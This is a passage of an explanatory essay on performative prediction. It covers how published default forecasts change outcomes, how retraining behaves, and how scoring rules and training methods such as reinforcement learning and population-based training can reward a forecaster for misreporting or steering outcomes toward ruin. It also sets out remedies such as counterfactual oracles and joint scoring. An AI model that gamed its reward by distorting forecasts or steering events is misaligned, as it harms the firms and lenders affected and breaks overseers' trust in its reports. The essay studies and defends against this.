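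Lenders with different thresholds can smooth out the jump. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the firm's risk rises from 10% to 60% in proportion to the share of lenders who refuse to renew. If their thresholds are spread evenly from 10% to 90%, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds about 0.6 points of risk within that range, and retraining brings the forecast to 10% from any starting point. If the thresholds are spread evenly from only 25% to 55%, each extra point within that range adds about 1.7 points, and a forecast of 60% can fulfil itself again. Lenders who follow the same rating rule, or depositors whose AI agents share a model, probably have thresholds that are close together.

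### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They used real records of 18,357 borrowers, with ten facts about each. About 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. The lender predicted defaults with logistic regression, a standard formula that turns such facts into a probability. After seeing each new model, the simulated applicants changed three of the facts to look safer: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. The lender then retrained on the altered records.

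Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change their records only slightly. When they could change them a lot, it never settled, and in a smaller version with two facts per borrower, the model swung back and forth. Another method, which takes one small step towards a better fit in each round, converged when applicants reacted weakly, even though none of the settings met the condition in its theorem. Retraining may therefore work somewhat more often than the theory guarantees.

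We can learn little about self-fulfilling warnings from this simulation, because the applicants only disguised their risk and the model never affected whether they defaulted. The researchers also designed the reaction to be smooth, so the simulation had nothing like a rating trigger. The lender saw the outcome for every applicant, whereas a real bank learns about repayment only from the loans it approves. Fybish and Susnjak list this missing data among the causes of feedback loops.

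### Strong and sudden reactions

Later work has weakened the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) assumes that the data depend on a model's predictions rather than its parameters. This suits modern AI systems better, because many different sets of parameters in a neural network give the same predictions, and lenders can react only to the predictions. The analysis still assumes that the data don't jump suddenly when the predictions change slightly.

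Strong reactions are a problem even when they are smooth. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once βε/γ is even slightly above one, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, the kind described earlier for depositors. Computer scientists doubt that there is an efficient general method for finding Nash equilibria. Any method that relies on retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

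These are worst cases for models with many parameters. If the forecast is a single probability and people's reaction changes gradually with it, a forecaster could publish 50%, see whether the true risk was higher or lower, and keep halving the range. Ten rounds would find a correct forecast to within a tenth of a percentage point. But the forecaster would first have to announce a 50% risk, which might ruin some of the firms, and the search could still end at the more harmful of two correct forecasts.

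Forecasters can deal with jumps by choosing their forecasts at random. In Perdomo's example from the first section, the true probability switches from one point above the forecast to one point below it once the forecast passes 50%. A forecaster who publishes 50% half the time and slightly more the other half is right on average. Perdomo proved that, as long as forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the facts used to predict them, an efficient method can find random forecasts that pass a chosen set of calibration tests however people react.

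In the same example, the random forecasts pass the calibration tests but are close to the least accurate ones available. Their Brier loss is about 0.25, the same as guessing 50% for every toss of a coin, and no fixed forecast does noticeably worse. If the forecaster published 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time and the loss would be only 0.01.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extended the idea from single forecasts to whole models. Their proof uses regret, the extra loss a training method has suffered compared with the best single model in hindsight. Some methods keep their average regret close to zero in the long run, even if an opponent picks the data after seeing the model. People who react to forecasts are no worse than such an opponent. So if the developer picks one of the past models at random each time, no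 single model would do noticeably better on the resulting data. This mixture of models is stable in that sense, and the proof requires no assumptions about how people react.

Retraining on the whole record instead of the latest year is one such method for losses with enough curvature. In the rescue example, a forecaster who starts at 25% and then publishes the average default rate to date would publish 60%, 35%, 27%, 35% and 30%, and stay close to 30% after that. Rescuers would step in after about six forecasts in ten, and on average 30% of firms would default.

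The forecasts would then be right on average, but about 20 points too high in some years and 30 points too low in others. Publishing 30% every year would be 20 points too high on average, since only 10% of firms would default, but it would have a lower Brier loss and save another 20 firms in every hundred. Random choice also raises a fairness question that matters more for firms than for coin tosses. An agency that chose its model at random could give identical firms different ratings, and only one of those ratings might set off a trigger.

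### Rival forecasters and long memories

Several forecasters often influence the same outcome, as Moody's, S&P and Fitch do. Earlier research by Adhyyan Narang and others showed that rivals who all retrain will reach a stable combination of models if the squares of their reaction ratios, βε/γ, add up to less than one. With three equally influential agencies, each ratio must be below about 0.58, and the limit falls as more forecasters join. Farina and Perdomo showed that no such limit is needed if every forecaster uses a low-regret method. The record of all their models together then forms a stable mixture, in which no forecaster could do noticeably better by switching to a single fixed model.

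The guarantee covers each forecaster's accuracy but not the health of the firms they rate. Three agencies would also be in a stable position if they all published 60% for the firm in the loan example. If lenders follow the lowest rating, one agency might be unable to improve the outcome alone.

People's reactions to old forecasts may also affect current outcomes. A bank that lost deposits after last year's false alarm is weaker this year, even if the latest forecast is reassuring. Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj studied a simple case in which each year's data are a blend of the previous year's data and the reaction to the current model. Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models. Their low-regret methods still produce a sequence of models that performs about as well as any single model would have on the same data.

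This result is of limited use to a regulator because it compares models "on the same data." If a harsh model weakened a group of banks in its first year, the comparison takes the later failures as given and measures only which model would have predicted them better. It doesn't count in a gentler model's favor that it would have prevented those failures. Farina and Perdomo leave open which kinds of reaction would make stable models optimal as well.

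Time is another obstacle, because a developer has to deploy a model to learn how people react to it. Their companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), greatly reduces the number of deployments needed. If the loss is convex, that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of digits of accuracy. When reactions are weak enough to satisfy the 2020 theorem, the developer can also average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model, instead of choosing among them at random.

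Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case at high accuracy. A social media company that updates its model a few dozen times a year might manage that many deployments. But if a model predicts bankruptcy within twelve months, the full results of each deployment take a year to arrive, so the search could take decades even with 20 parameters.

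## Does rewarding accuracy teach a predictor to steer outcomes?

Rewarding accuracy can teach a predictor to steer outcomes, but only if its training reflects how its published forecasts affected those outcomes. Such a predictor can raise its score by making what happens to firms easier to predict, even if this ruins some of them or requires publishing numbers that are wrong by its own estimates. The evidence for this is proofs and small simulations. Researchers have recently trained language models to forecast, but they used events that the models' forecasts could not have changed.

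Researchers usually reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an honest report as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Brier loss is one example. If a firm's true risk of default is q and the forecaster publishes p, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the unpredictability of the outcome, which is greatest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. If q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, and does best by publishing q. But if the forecast changes the risk, q becomes f(p), and the forecaster can reduce either term. As Boeken and colleagues point out, McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that forecasts do not change the risk.

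### Accurate but ruinous, or simply wrong

In the harsher version of the earlier loan example, a firm's risk of default is 10% if its lenders renew their loans and 95% if they refuse, and the lenders follow the published forecast. In a second example, the risk changes gradually, according to f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. (Both examples are invented.)

| Example | Published forecast | True risk | Error term | Unpredictability term | Expected Brier loss |
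|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders may refuse | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lenders may refuse | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Gradual reaction | 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Gradual reaction | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradual reaction | 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

In the first example, both forecasts are correct, but the 95% forecast has about half the expected loss of the other. A forecaster who wanted only a good score would publish 95%, and 85 more firms in every hundred would default.

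Expected Brier loss is lower when the outcome is closer to certain, whether that outcome is ruin or survival. If the firm's risk were 1% when lenders renewed, the expected loss would be 0.0099 and the reassuring forecast would score better. The incentive to ruin a firm is therefore greatest when the firm is already in some trouble, because its survival is fairly uncertain even if lenders renew.

In the second example, 50% is the only correct forecast, but it has the worst score. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are each wrong by 20 points, but they move the outcome's probability far enough from 50% to more than make up for the error.

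The newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues, in which readers react to a forecast of a bank run, combines both problems. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both correct, each with an expected Brier loss of 0.09. But if the newspaper announced that a run was certain, the true risk would be 94.6% and the expected loss only 0.054, the lowest of any forecast.

### Why honesty rarely gets the best score

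Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches the probability the forecaster expects once the forecast is out. They proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest forecast scores best when forecasts have no effect), people could react to forecasts in a way that makes exactly one forecast honest but lets another score better. This can happen even when people react weakly.

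To see why, suppose a firm's risk is 30% after a forecast of 30%, and each point on the forecast moves the risk by 0.2 points in the same direction (these numbers are also invented). Publishing 29% lowers the risk to 29.8%. The forecast is now 0.8 points too low, which adds 0.00006 to the expected Brier loss, but the outcome is more predictable, which subtracts 0.0008. The error adds so little at first because Brier loss squares it. The expected loss keeps falling until the forecast reaches 23.3%, where the true risk is 28.7%.

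For Brier loss, the best forecast between 0% and 100% satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function, the number of points by which the risk moves for each point on the forecast. The error on the left is zero only if the slope is zero at that forecast or the forecast is exactly 50%. Even 50% may be the worst choice, as in the second example. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that this is typical. If we draw a smooth reaction at random from a broad class, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

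The formula also caps the error at half the steepest slope. If a one-point change in the forecast never moves the risk by more than 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most 10 points and is at most 12.5 points from the correct forecast. Once the slope reaches one, the theory no longer limits the distance from the correct forecast. Neither limit covers the sudden jump that a rating trigger can cause.

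The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, reduces the problem but does not remove it. The limit on the error is a little under half the limit under Brier loss. In the second example, the best-scoring forecast becomes about 16.5% or 83.5%, each wrong by 13 percentage points.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with Brier scoring and linear reactions. With two possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common, and the worst errors reached the theoretical limit for slopes up to one half. They then drew 1,000 random reactions for forecasts over five outcomes, 948 of which finished computing in time. The average error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, was 0.10. That is about the error of a forecast that is 7 points too high for one outcome and 7 points too low for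 another. The results show how large the errors can be, but because these reactions were random, they don't show the size of errors in real ratings or bankruptcy forecasts.

### Can a better scoring rule fix it?

For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error as small as we like. Under these rules, the penalty for a small misreport rises exponentially with the probability. To keep the error below one point in the second example, such a rule would have to penalize a small misreport near 67% about 22,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that limits the error this tightly has a similar defect.

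With three or more outcomes, such as survival, restructuring and liquidation, no rule, however impractical, can make the error arbitrarily small. If we know only the maximum strength of the reaction, the error we must allow grows at least in proportion to that maximum when reactions are weak.

The exponential rules also still favour some correct forecasts over others. A developer might use this by adding a bonus whenever the firm survives. The rule remains proper because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast itself. In the first example, a bonus of 1 would make the 10% forecast far more attractive than the 95% one. This resembles Manso's proposal that borrowers pay a rating agency for as long as they stay in business. But a forecaster who is rewarded for the firm's survival has a reason to understate the risk. In the second example, the forecaster would publish 0%, although the true risk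 would then be 20%.

### Drift and reversion

How a score-seeking forecaster distorts its forecasts depends on how people react. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, compares two kinds of reaction. Under drift, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b

Here b is the probability if the forecast had no influence, and α is the strength of the reaction to the forecast. The second example above uses α = 0.6 and b = 50%. A score-seeking forecaster understates probabilities below 50% and overstates those above it.

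With Brier loss and a fairly weak reaction of α = 0.2, this forecaster would publish 0% for every firm whose underlying risk was below 12.5%. That includes most firms, so it would declare most of them perfectly safe. The false reassurance would help them a little, for example by cutting a 10% risk to 8%, but lenders could no longer tell a firm with a 1% risk from one with a 10% risk. The forecasts would also push firms whose risk was already above 50% closer to failure.

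Under reversion, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain. In Chan's example, voters who hear that their candidate is almost sure to win stay at home, which makes the result closer. The forecaster can then score better by understating its confidence. If a candidate would have an 80% chance of winning without the forecast (an invented figure), the forecaster gets the best Brier score by publishing about 68%, which leaves the true chance at about 76%.

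A forecaster seeking the best score would distort its numbers in opposite directions under the two kinds of reaction, so nobody can correct those numbers without knowing how people react. Chan found no single scoring rule that produced the most honest forecasts under both.

Chan also considers audits that penalise the forecaster for misreporting. Larger penalties bring the forecast closer to the truth, but under a strictly proper rule no finite penalty makes honesty the best choice unless the underlying probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Combining audits with a flat salary solves this, because the forecaster no longer gains from a predictable outcome. But the auditor would need an independent estimate of the true probability, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

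### What different kinds of training reward

All of these results assume a forecaster who knows how people will react to the forecast and deliberately seeks the best expected score. Training may or may not produce such a forecaster. Treutlein and Hudson show in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that two training methods can lead to different forecasts even with the same scoring rule and data.

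A model that learns from old records cannot steer the outcomes it is scored on. Every firm in the records has already failed or survived, so the model can score better only by matching what happened. If past warnings caused some of those failures, the model will learn the resulting pattern, but causing more failures would not improve its score.

Retraining on data that the model has influenced exposes it to its own effects, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for them. After each outcome, training adjusts the model toward forecasts that would have scored better given what happened. It treats the outcome as fixed (programmers call this a stop-gradient), although a different forecast might have changed it. In the second example, if a model published a forecast of 30%, then 38% of firms would default and training would raise the forecast. It would eventually reach 50%, which is the honest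 forecast but has the worst score. When there are several correct forecasts, the starting point helps determine which one the model reaches, as in the earlier retraining examples.

Reinforcement learning rewards steering if forecasts are published before the outcomes resolve. The model tries different forecasts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each score reflects any effect the forecast had on the outcome. In the second example, forecasts near 0% or 100% would score better than 50%, so the model would learn to publish them. It wouldn't need to understand lenders or intend to influence them. Treutlein and Hudson note that this applies both to policy-gradient methods, which adjust how often a model makes each choice, and to Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that the simulated fund investors used.

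| Training | Could its forecasts change the outcomes? | Does it reward steering? | Likely forecast in the second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | No | No | Whatever the records suggest |
| Ordinary retraining on new outcomes | Yes | No | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning after publication | Yes | Yes | 0% or 100% |

Some researchers deliberately build the effect of deployment into training. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) describes a method that deploys slightly different models and uses the differences in results to estimate how people respond. This makes sense if the loss measures something people want to reduce, such as the number of failures. If it measures only forecasting error, the same method will steer towards outcomes that are easy to predict. Starting at 40% in the second example, it would move towards 0%, because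 lower forecasts score better.

### Incentives hidden in the training process

A developer can also reward steering by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they will receive. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the training method could learn that behaviour, and pursued if the learner adopts it. An incentive can therefore be present but stay hidden until a seemingly harmless change to the training reveals it.

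Researchers built two very simple tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best prediction for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round. A learner that does this gets a worse score in the current round in exchange for an easier task in the next.

Learners trained the ordinary way passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, although the scoring rule was the same. Each learner's own training did not reward the later benefit, but the replacement step favored learners that had made their task easier.

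The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate. Ordinary training passed again, and population-based training often failed. Q-learning sometimes failed even without selection between learners. In three of five runs, it continued to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so when it cooperated, it tended to be receiving the reward for having cooperated in the previous round.

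They also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed readers' interests and affected which readers came back. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate but changed the readers faster. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method strengthened them. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that testing a weak forecaster could miss an effect that would appear in a more accurate one.

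Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but didn't work well in the recommender simulation.

Something similar could happen when a company chooses between finished models. In another invented case, a data provider gives each of 20 default models its own group of 100 firms like the one in the first example. Ten models publish a 10% chance of default and ten publish 95%, and after a year the provider keeps those with the lowest Brier loss. If we compare one model of each kind, the ruinous 95% model will have the lower loss about nine times in ten. The provider would be rewarding steering even if it had trained every model on old records.

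### Language models trained to forecast

Recent forecasting models are trained by reinforcement learning with proper scoring rules, but mostly on events that were already over. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a fairly small model on past questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. The model matched or beat OpenAI's o1 in accuracy. Its reported trading gains came from simulated bets, which could not move real prices.

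In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the logarithmic score to train a model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. The model saw only articles published before each question's cutoff date, and a second model with access to later news determined what had happened. On human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training cut the Brier loss from 0.247 to 0.179. Turtel and colleagues describe the outcomes as "independent of the model" and say they did not evaluate feedback after deployment.

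In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a Brier reward on about 10,000 questions whose answers were already known. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They let the model search the web during training but removed information from after each question's cutoff date. Because the outcomes in both projects were already settled, a forecast made during training could not affect the event it was about.

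Developers have a practical reason to use past events. *OpenForecaster* explains that waiting for future events would make the feedback too slow.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the risky arrangement. Every evening, the system asked models about 500 events due to resolve the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. It stored the forecasts, looked up the answers about 24 hours later, and used the negative Brier loss as the reward. Three small open models became more accurate over eight days of training. The forecasts came before the outcomes, but the system had no step for publishing them, and publishing a forecast could not have led anyone to change the temperature in Dallas.

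These projects also share a training method that might weaken the incentive even if the forecasts were public. The model makes several forecasts for each question, usually four or eight, and each is rewarded by how far it beats the group's average. Suppose all eight forecasts give a firm a high probability of default, and the developer publishes one of them, and lenders withdraw in response. If the firm then defaults, all eight forecasts score well, so the published one gains little over the others. This is a deduction from the training formula, and none of these papers tests it. Any protection would disappear if the developer later chose between models based on their track records on live forecasts.

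### How strong is the sceptics' case?

Sceptics reply that training cannot teach a model to steer outcomes unless its published forecasts can affect its reward. They are right about the training itself, so the training in the projects above did not teach steering. For training to teach steering, a forecast has to reach people who can change the outcome, they have to react before the outcome is resolved, and the training has to reward forecasts that led to more predictable outcomes.

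Most forecasts don't affect the outcomes they predict. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, finds the self-fulfilling effect strongest in financial markets, where the people who see the forecast also largely determine the outcome. Its claim about elections is more cautious, because donors and journalists respond to polls, debates and party data as well as market prices. Forecasts of financial distress are therefore among the most likely to teach a model to steer outcomes.

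Chance can also hide a weak incentive. In the example with a 30% risk and a slope of 0.2, the best distortion reduces the expected Brier loss by only 0.0027. A developer would need about 37,000 firms at each of the two forecasts to see that difference clearly, and the main American study of going-concern opinions had only 20,773 observations. When lenders react as strongly as in the first example, about a hundred firms at each forecast are usually enough. Models are therefore much more likely to learn steering where forecasts can set off rating triggers or runs than where reactions are mild.

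A forecast can also affect the model's reward without changing the event it predicts. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes rewarding a model partly for agreeing with prediction-market prices, on the grounds that they are good estimates and especially useful when similar events are rare. If traders follow the model's published forecasts, the price will move towards them and the model will be rewarded for its own influence. Using prices from before the forecasts were published would avoid this.

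It is harder to tell whether a model could steer outcomes without ever having been rewarded for it. A very capable model might infer from its general knowledge that an alarming forecast would fulfil itself. To steer, it would also have to keep trying to score well after training, when people use it. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that a model may pursue a different goal in new situations from the one its training rewarded. The forecasting experiments described here don't test for this, because they measure accuracy on events that the model cannot influence.

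A model with no incentive to steer outcomes can still cause the same harm. As in the earlier retraining example, old records can lead it to forecast ruin, and the forecast can then bring that ruin about.

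## Which ways of asking for forecasts remove the incentive to steer?

In theory, a developer can stop rewarding a predictor for steering outcomes in several ways: by scoring only the forecasts that nobody read, by asking for a separate forecast for each decision and adjusting the score, or by scoring predictors against each other. The evidence consists of proofs and small simulations, and the proofs rely on conditions that lenders and rating agencies would find hard to meet.

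The harsher loan example from the previous section can test each method. The firm's (invented) risk of default is 10% if its lenders renew and 95% if they refuse. They refuse after any forecast of 30% or more, so publishing 95% gets the best Brier score.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle", an oracle being an AI that only answers questions. After the system makes a forecast, a random draw decides whether anyone will see it. Usually people read the forecast and the system gets no reward. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which the draw hides the forecast from everyone. A program then stores the forecast, waits for the outcome and calculates the reward with a proper scoring rule.

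Since only unread forecasts are rewarded, the system can't increase its reward by frightening its readers. Its best forecast is the true probability of the event if nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which the real outcome after publication has no effect on the reward.

In the loan example, lenders renew when they see no forecast, so the system reports 10%. They also renew after reading the 10%, so the forecast is correct. In the earlier rescue example, the risk is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing 60% brings in rescuers, who cut the risk to 10%. The forecast is then 50 points too high, but it gave the rescuers the warning they needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want predictions that prevent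 themselves from coming true.

The method can also do harm, even though the system has no incentive to ruin a firm. Suppose a weaker firm has a 35% risk if nobody publishes a forecast (another invented figure). The system would report 35%, the lenders would respond by refusing to renew, and the risk would rise to 95%.

*Contest*, a 2019 post inviting questions for such oracles, says that their answers may be about "another world, that we don't inhabit". Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once a forecast was public, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell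 to zero, but the companies with published forecasts made 30% more than it had predicted.

Training is slow because the system learns only from hidden forecasts. If a data provider had as many observations as the main American study of going-concern opinions and hid 1% of its forecasts, the system could train on only about 208 observations, including about five bankruptcies. Hiding more forecasts would produce more data but leave more creditors without a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a system that avoids this trade-off by hiding forecasts only within the model of the world it uses for planning. But then nobody observes what happens without a forecast, so the accuracy of the answer depends on that model.

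The forecast also has to stay hidden until the outcome is known. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first might then predict what happens when people read the second one's answer. For a twelve-month default forecast, investors could therefore go a year without a replacement forecast. If three agencies rate the same firm, hiding one rating shows only what happens when investors can still read the other two.

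*Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that the safety of these systems depends on how the model internally represents the situation where nobody reads its forecast, and that the reward alone does not determine this representation.

### A forecast for each decision

An overall default forecast combines a guess about what the lenders will do with a guess about how that will affect the firm. A conditional forecast separates the two guesses, which resolves the prophet's dilemma. In the rescue example, a 10% chance of default with a rescue and a 60% chance without one are both right whatever the rescuers do.

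This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision it is conditional on:

P(default | decision, forecast) = P(default | decision)

Boeken and colleagues proved that, if we know only which things can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the condition. If it can affect the outcome in any other way, there are possible reactions for which no conditional forecast is correct.

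Financial warnings often affect a firm through groups other than its lenders. An alarming forecast might lead suppliers to demand cash on delivery, raising the firm's risk from 10% to 25% even if the lenders renew (invented figures). The forecaster would then need to give four probabilities, one for each combination of what the lenders and the suppliers do. Ten groups with two choices each would require 1,024.

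The basic version of the theory also assumes that nothing unseen influences both the decision and the outcome. But lenders may refuse a loan because they privately know that the firm is in trouble. Firms that were refused loans would then fail more often partly because they were already in trouble, and a forecaster who relied on past records would overestimate the damage from refusing. Auditors' private information creates the same problem.

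Even if both conditions hold, the forecaster may still have an incentive to misreport. Suppose a single bank holds the whole loan in the harsher example. It wants the firm to survive, so it chooses whichever option has the lower forecast risk. An honest forecaster reports a 10% risk if the bank renews and 95% if it refuses. The bank renews, and the expected Brier loss is 0.09. If the forecaster reports 96% for renewal and 95% for refusal, the bank refuses, and the expected loss is only 0.0475. Because the bank never renews, nobody finds out that the 96% was false.

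Boeken and colleagues proved that switching to another ordinary scoring rule is not a general fix for the incentive to steer. The proof covers any rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of a predictable outcome can score better than a perfect forecast of an unpredictable one. Under each such rule, people could react to forecasts in a way that lets the forecaster score better by misreporting.

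Sometimes even the forecast for the action people take is wrong. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives an example in which one action leads to the outcome 50% of the time and another 25% of the time. Correct forecasts for both actions lead people to take the first, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. Forecasting 40% for both leads people to take the second, which lowers the expected loss to 0.21 even though the forecast for that action is 15 points too high.

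### Two ways to repair the score

Boeken and colleagues' first remedy is to pay the forecaster mainly according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. The bank might pay 1 if the firm survives and nothing if it defaults. The forecaster then gains when the bank makes the better decision, but gains nothing from accurate numbers as long as they lead the bank to renew. The bank therefore adds a smaller payment for the accuracy of the forecast for the decision it takes. This payment must always be less than the difference in the forecaster's expected main payment between the two decisions, so that the forecaster never gains by causing the worse one.

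In this example, renewing the loan raises the chance of survival by 85 points. The bank could reward accuracy by paying half of one minus the Brier loss, up to 0.5. An honest forecaster then expects about 1.36, and one who reports 96% and 95% expects about 0.53.

This remedy requires the bank to say exactly what it wants and then act on it. If the bank cared only about its own money, a forecaster paid for the firm's survival would have a reason to understate the risk. The payment for accuracy also has to be tiny if two decisions might be almost equally good. The forecast for the decision the bank rejects remains untested.

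The second remedy scores only the forecaster's error and removes the reward for predictability. If the forecaster gives the same forecast p to n similar firms that face the same decision, and a share s of them default, the penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The first term is the squared gap between the default rate and the forecast. The second removes the part of this squared gap expected from luck alone. On average, the penalty is the square of the forecaster's true error. A forecaster who correctly publishes 95% no longer scores better than one who correctly publishes 10%, since both have an expected penalty of zero. The method needs at least two firms for each decision, though with so few the penalty would be very noisy.

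This measure can also be used for single overall forecasts, if a correct one exists. For conditional forecasts, it also makes retraining much easier. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, and people sometimes make each possible decision regardless of the forecast, one round of retraining on enough data gives a correct model that is both stable and optimal by this measure. But lenders who always follow a rating never renew a loan after a bad rating, so there is no record of what would have happened if they had.

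The formula also assumes that firms default independently, which they don't in a financial crisis. If the correlation between any two defaults is c, the average penalty is too large by c × q(1 − q), where q is the true risk. With a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the expected penalty is 0.009 for a correct forecast of 10% and 0.00475 for a correct forecast of 95%. The forecaster again has a reason to prefer that the risk of default be 95%, though a weaker one than under the ordinary Brier score.

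### Setting predictors against each other

Scoring predictors against each other removes the benefit of steering toward a more predictable outcome, because that outcome raises their rivals' scores too. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) scores each predictor by subtracting its rivals' average score from its own.

In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, this care cuts the risk from 90% to 20%. A single predictor gets its best score by forecasting exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care and the risk stays at 90%. If the hospital asks for conditional forecasts, the predictor does best by reporting a 90% risk without extra care and a slightly higher risk with it, so the hospital again gives none.

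In the loan example, suppose the bank asks two predictors for conditional forecasts and uses the more hopeful one for each decision. If both are honest, the bank renews and both score zero. If one reports a 96% risk after renewal, the bank relies on the other's 10% forecast and renews anyway, and the misreporting predictor loses to its rival by about 0.74. If both misreport, the bank refuses to renew and they tie, but either could win by switching to the honest forecast.

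Hudson proved that when all the predictors know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the best action and gets an honest forecast of its result. With two predictors, the bank can also average their forecasts, provided its preferences meet a standard condition of decision theory. Among scoring rules that need no information about which outcomes people prefer, only this kind of competition gives the guarantee, so a developer is unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

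The list of decisions has to be detailed, because "renew the loan" doesn't specify the interest rate or the collateral, and a predictor might still influence those. Hudson shows that the bank can narrow down a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking for forecasts about each half. A thousand possible loan terms would take about ten rounds.

Unequal knowledge is a bigger problem. Suppose one predictor knows nothing and gives every firm a 50% risk. Its Brier loss is always 0.25, so subtracting its score doesn't change the incentives of a better-informed rival, which again gains from a predictable outcome. Rating agencies can have different information about a firm, and so can competing AI systems. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson's longer account of the work, suggests using copies of one model. But each copy would have to treat the other's forecast as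 fixed even though both will reason alike, and Hudson says that how to ensure this is an unsolved problem.

The guarantee also assumes that the predictors can influence events only through their forecasts. A predictor that could also sell the firm's shares or lobby its lenders would have other ways to make its own forecast come true and its rival's fail.

Ordinary prediction markets are competitive too, but they don't match every trader with an equally informed rival. Schitter and Abriola (2025) model a market whose forecasts influence the event and study how far the traders' best forecasts can be from the event's true probability.

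Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker usually chose the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson deliberately rewarded models during training for influencing that choice. Models trained alone became the most accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. When models were trained against a rival, both their accuracy about actions in general and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

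In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed this behavior faster and more completely than ending the reward for it. Competition between identical predictions worked no better than ending the reward. The simulation is good evidence that the incentives work as the theory says, but it is very different from a market with thousands of creditors and agencies that disagree.

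### Giving the forecast less influence

Another approach weakens the reaction to the forecast. Under Brier loss, the error in the best-scoring forecast is at most half the steepest slope of the response function. In an invented example, the slope is 0.6 when all lenders read the forecast. If they all have equal influence, showing it to only a tenth of them cuts the slope to 0.06 and the largest possible error from 30 percentage points to 3. But if one of the chosen lenders holds most of the debt, the restriction has little effect. Confidential bank ratings limit the audience in this way, though they still reach a supervisor with the power to close the bank.

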